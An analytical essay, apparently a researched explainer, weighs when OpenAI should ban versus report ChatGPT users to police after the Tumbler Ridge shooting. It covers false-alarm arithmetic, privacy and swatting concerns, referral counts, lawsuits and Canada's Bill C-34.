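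Suppose a ban does 1 unit of harm to a harmless user and prevents 49 units if the user is dangerous. By the cost rule, the threshold for a ban is 2%. If a police report does 200 units of harm to a harmless user and prevents 1,800 if the user is dangerous, the threshold for a report is 10%. With these numbers, OpenAI should ban but not report a user who has a 5% chance of being dangerous.

A ban is also easier to justify than this calculation suggests. Reviewers can see in the text whether somebody broke the rules, but to decide on a report, they have to predict what that person will do. And OpenAI lets people appeal a ban.

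The two decisions affect each other, though. Once OpenAI bans a user, it may never see the later message that would have justified a report. Banning someone and waiting for better evidence therefore makes little sense, so a reviewer who is almost sure enough to call the police has some reason either to call when closing the account or to leave the account open and keep watching it.

OpenAI's other responses have their own thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that ChatGPT directed suicidal users to crisis hotlines and that OpenAI didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. Even when a user is very likely to be in danger, a police visit may not help. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if it detects acute distress.

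Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes milder measures against violence that OpenAI announced in October 2026. ChatGPT would answer more cautiously after warning signs in recent chats, and OpenAI planned to let it end conversations that fixate on violence. The company was also working to apply the stricter limits to anyone it predicted to be under 18, even if their chats showed no violent intent. That would make a false alarm in age prediction more harmful, because an adult misclassified as a minor would lose more.

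### Should OpenAI report more people?

The first argument for reporting more is that eight people died, and a conversation with the police in June 2025 might have prevented their deaths. Some of OpenAI's safety staff wanted to contact the police. The old criteria were also hard for a chat log to meet, since a person can plan an attack without telling a chatbot where and when it will happen.

Some of OpenAI's reports to law enforcement lead to arrests. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a financial analyst in Florida who told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she often went and planned to wait for her in a car park with a gun. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

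This case is good evidence that OpenAI should report some users, but it doesn't support looser criteria. The man had named a target, a means and a date, so OpenAI would probably have reported him under the old criteria too. We also can't be sure that the report saved a life. His lawyer said he owned no guns, and once the police stop someone, the outcome looks the same whether or not he would have killed.

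In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Canadian law professor Michael Geist argues against a lower threshold for reporting users to the police. He accepts that with hindsight a report would have been better than a ban, but he thinks a company should be judged on whether its procedures were sound and whether it followed them. He warns that if the threshold is too low, users could face "police investigations or worse". He also expects that any duty to report would spread, because technology companies handle nearly everything people write, including emails, text messages and stored documents.

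The privacy objection is weaker for ChatGPT than for those other services, because OpenAI already scans conversations automatically and would do so at any reporting threshold. Lowering the threshold means that employees and police officers read more conversations, which reduces users' privacy, but by less than starting to scan would. For a service that doesn't scan its users' messages, a duty to report could introduce the surveillance that Geist fears.

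Futurism raised a different problem, swatting. Someone could pose as another person and make violent threats to ChatGPT to send the police to that person's home. A higher threshold gives little protection, because the impostor can make the threat as specific as the criteria require. Reviewers would need some way to check who was typing.

Reporting more people to the police could also drive dangerous users elsewhere. According to OpenAI, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked ChatGPT's newer updates and would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) takes this from the company's defence in court, so it is not neutral evidence. But if ordinary refusals can make a user leave, the prospect of a police visit surely can too. OpenAI would then catch a smaller share of dangerous people than it expected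 from its old data.

### What one known miss can show

After an attack, journalists and lawyers look through the attacker's past for warning signs, and they usually find some. Van Rootselaar had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. Cases like hers show that attackers often give warnings, but not how many people give the same warnings and never hurt anyone. The burden of reporting every warning depends on that number.

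Suppose that ten of 500 million users will commit a mass shooting this year, and that eight of the ten write the sort of thing she wrote. Also suppose that OpenAI reports everyone who writes it to the police, who stop half of the attackers they hear about. The next table shows how the result depends on how many other users write the same sort of thing.

| Share of other users who write such things | Harmless people reported | Harmless people reported per shooting prevented |
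|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 500 | 125 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 12,500 |

Most people would accept 125 mistaken reports to prevent a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge. Many would hesitate at 12,500, particularly if some of those reports brought armed officers to the door. The shooting is equally terrible in every row, so knowing about it doesn't help determine which row is closest to the truth. Anyone who argues for a lower threshold from one known miss also has to know roughly how many more harmless people would be reported.

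People whom OpenAI reports to the police by mistake are hard to count. If the police question someone who was writing a crime novel, that person may never learn that the report came from OpenAI, and may not want to talk about the visit. OpenAI may not hear what the police found. But when OpenAI misses an attacker, the attack is reported around the world.

With age prediction, by contrast, wrongly restricting an adult is the more visible error. Adults put in teen mode get an email about it and complain online, while a teenager with the adult version has good reason to keep quiet, so that error usually becomes public only after something terrible happens. Complaints therefore push OpenAI to restrict fewer adults, and public outrage pushes it to report more people to the police, regardless of which error does more harm.

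A review of old cases could provide much of the missing evidence. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that in March 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess whether the police should see each message it had flagged in the past year. Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* reported that it was unclear whether the company had agreed.

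Solomon wanted the review to find dangerous people, but it would also test the new criteria. OpenAI could count how many old cases it would refer to the police under the new criteria and how many it had referred under the old ones. The change would be easy to defend if the difference were a few dozen cases, and much harder if it were tens of thousands. The company could publish these counts without giving the police any names.

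### Two hundred referrals

In its October post, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no breakdown. With 500 million users, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.00004% even if 200 referrals were all mistakes. The rate would therefore be tiny whether precision, the share of referrals that were correct, was 5% or 95%.

The total still limits how many referrals can be false alarms. If OpenAI makes about 200 referrals a quarter, it reports at most about 800 harmless people a year. If those referrals prevent even one mass shooting a year, the new criteria are well worth it. If they prevent one every ten years, or one per 8,000 or so reports, reasonable people could disagree, although referrals can also prevent smaller attacks.

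At 200 a quarter, referrals are not as numerous as Geist's February warning against "opening the police-reporting floodgates" suggested. Measuring how much the new criteria affected that number would require a comparable count from before OpenAI loosened them.

Police referrals, which OpenAI decides to make itself, are easy to confuse with emergency requests, in which a government asks OpenAI for a user's data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests for January to June 2026. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists ten for the second half of 2025, and the company disclosed data in response to one of them.

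The first of these pages also lists 126,597 reports about child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Per quarter, that is about 300 times the number of violence referrals. One problem may be far more common than the other, but the law also requires OpenAI to report child abuse material, whereas OpenAI has set its own standard for reporting threats of violence.

Geist proposes that companies publish their standards for reporting users, and yearly totals of what they disclose to the police. Both would help, and OpenAI has gone some way towards each. But the totals wouldn't show how many of the people reported were harmless. To work that out, the police would have to tell the company how each case ended, and someone would have to decide how to count cases in which officers visited and nothing more happened.

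### The courts and Bill C-34

Thirty new plaintiffs joined the legal action against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). The government of British Columbia sued on September 21, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who recommended contacting the police (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, also said that the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

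On December 3 a federal judge in California rejected OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's conversations secret and allowed only narrow redactions. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes the judge describing the shooter as someone who had "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". Outsiders may now be able to assess how strong the evidence was, at least in this case.

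Four days later OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it doesn't have the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. Altman had apologised in the spring for not alerting the police, but an apology doesn't establish a legal duty. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those totals support its claim that the chatbot often behaved well, but they also suggest that the company had a great deal of evidence that something was wrong. They don't show how much of that evidence came before the June 2025 ban.

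The outcome will affect the threshold for reporting. If OpenAI has to pay for misses, it will have the same incentive to report doubtful cases as it has with child abuse material. If it owes victims nothing, its only reasons to report anyone will be moral concern and its reputation.

Canada's proposed online safety law, Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would make part of this decision for companies. It would require crisis protocols for suicide, self-harm and violence, according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Under section 51, a chatbot would have to interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (JCCF), an advocacy group, objects in *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that a company can't find these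 conversations without examining a vast number of lawful ones. An interruption does far less harm than a police report, so a much lower threshold is reasonable, but interrupting could still cut off someone trying to talk through their anger.

The bill would leave the question of when to call the police to a new Digital Safety Commission, which could issue guidance. Companies that broke the law could face penalties of up to 20 million Canadian dollars or 5% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to GALA's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises the Bar for Social Media Platforms*. B.C. Attorney General Niki Sharma welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, as reported in Winnipeg Free Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

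The bill was still before Parliament on October 19, when the justice minister tabled a statement on how it could affect constitutional rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among those rights. The commission would also have the right to access companies' data, which it could use to find out how many harmless people they report.
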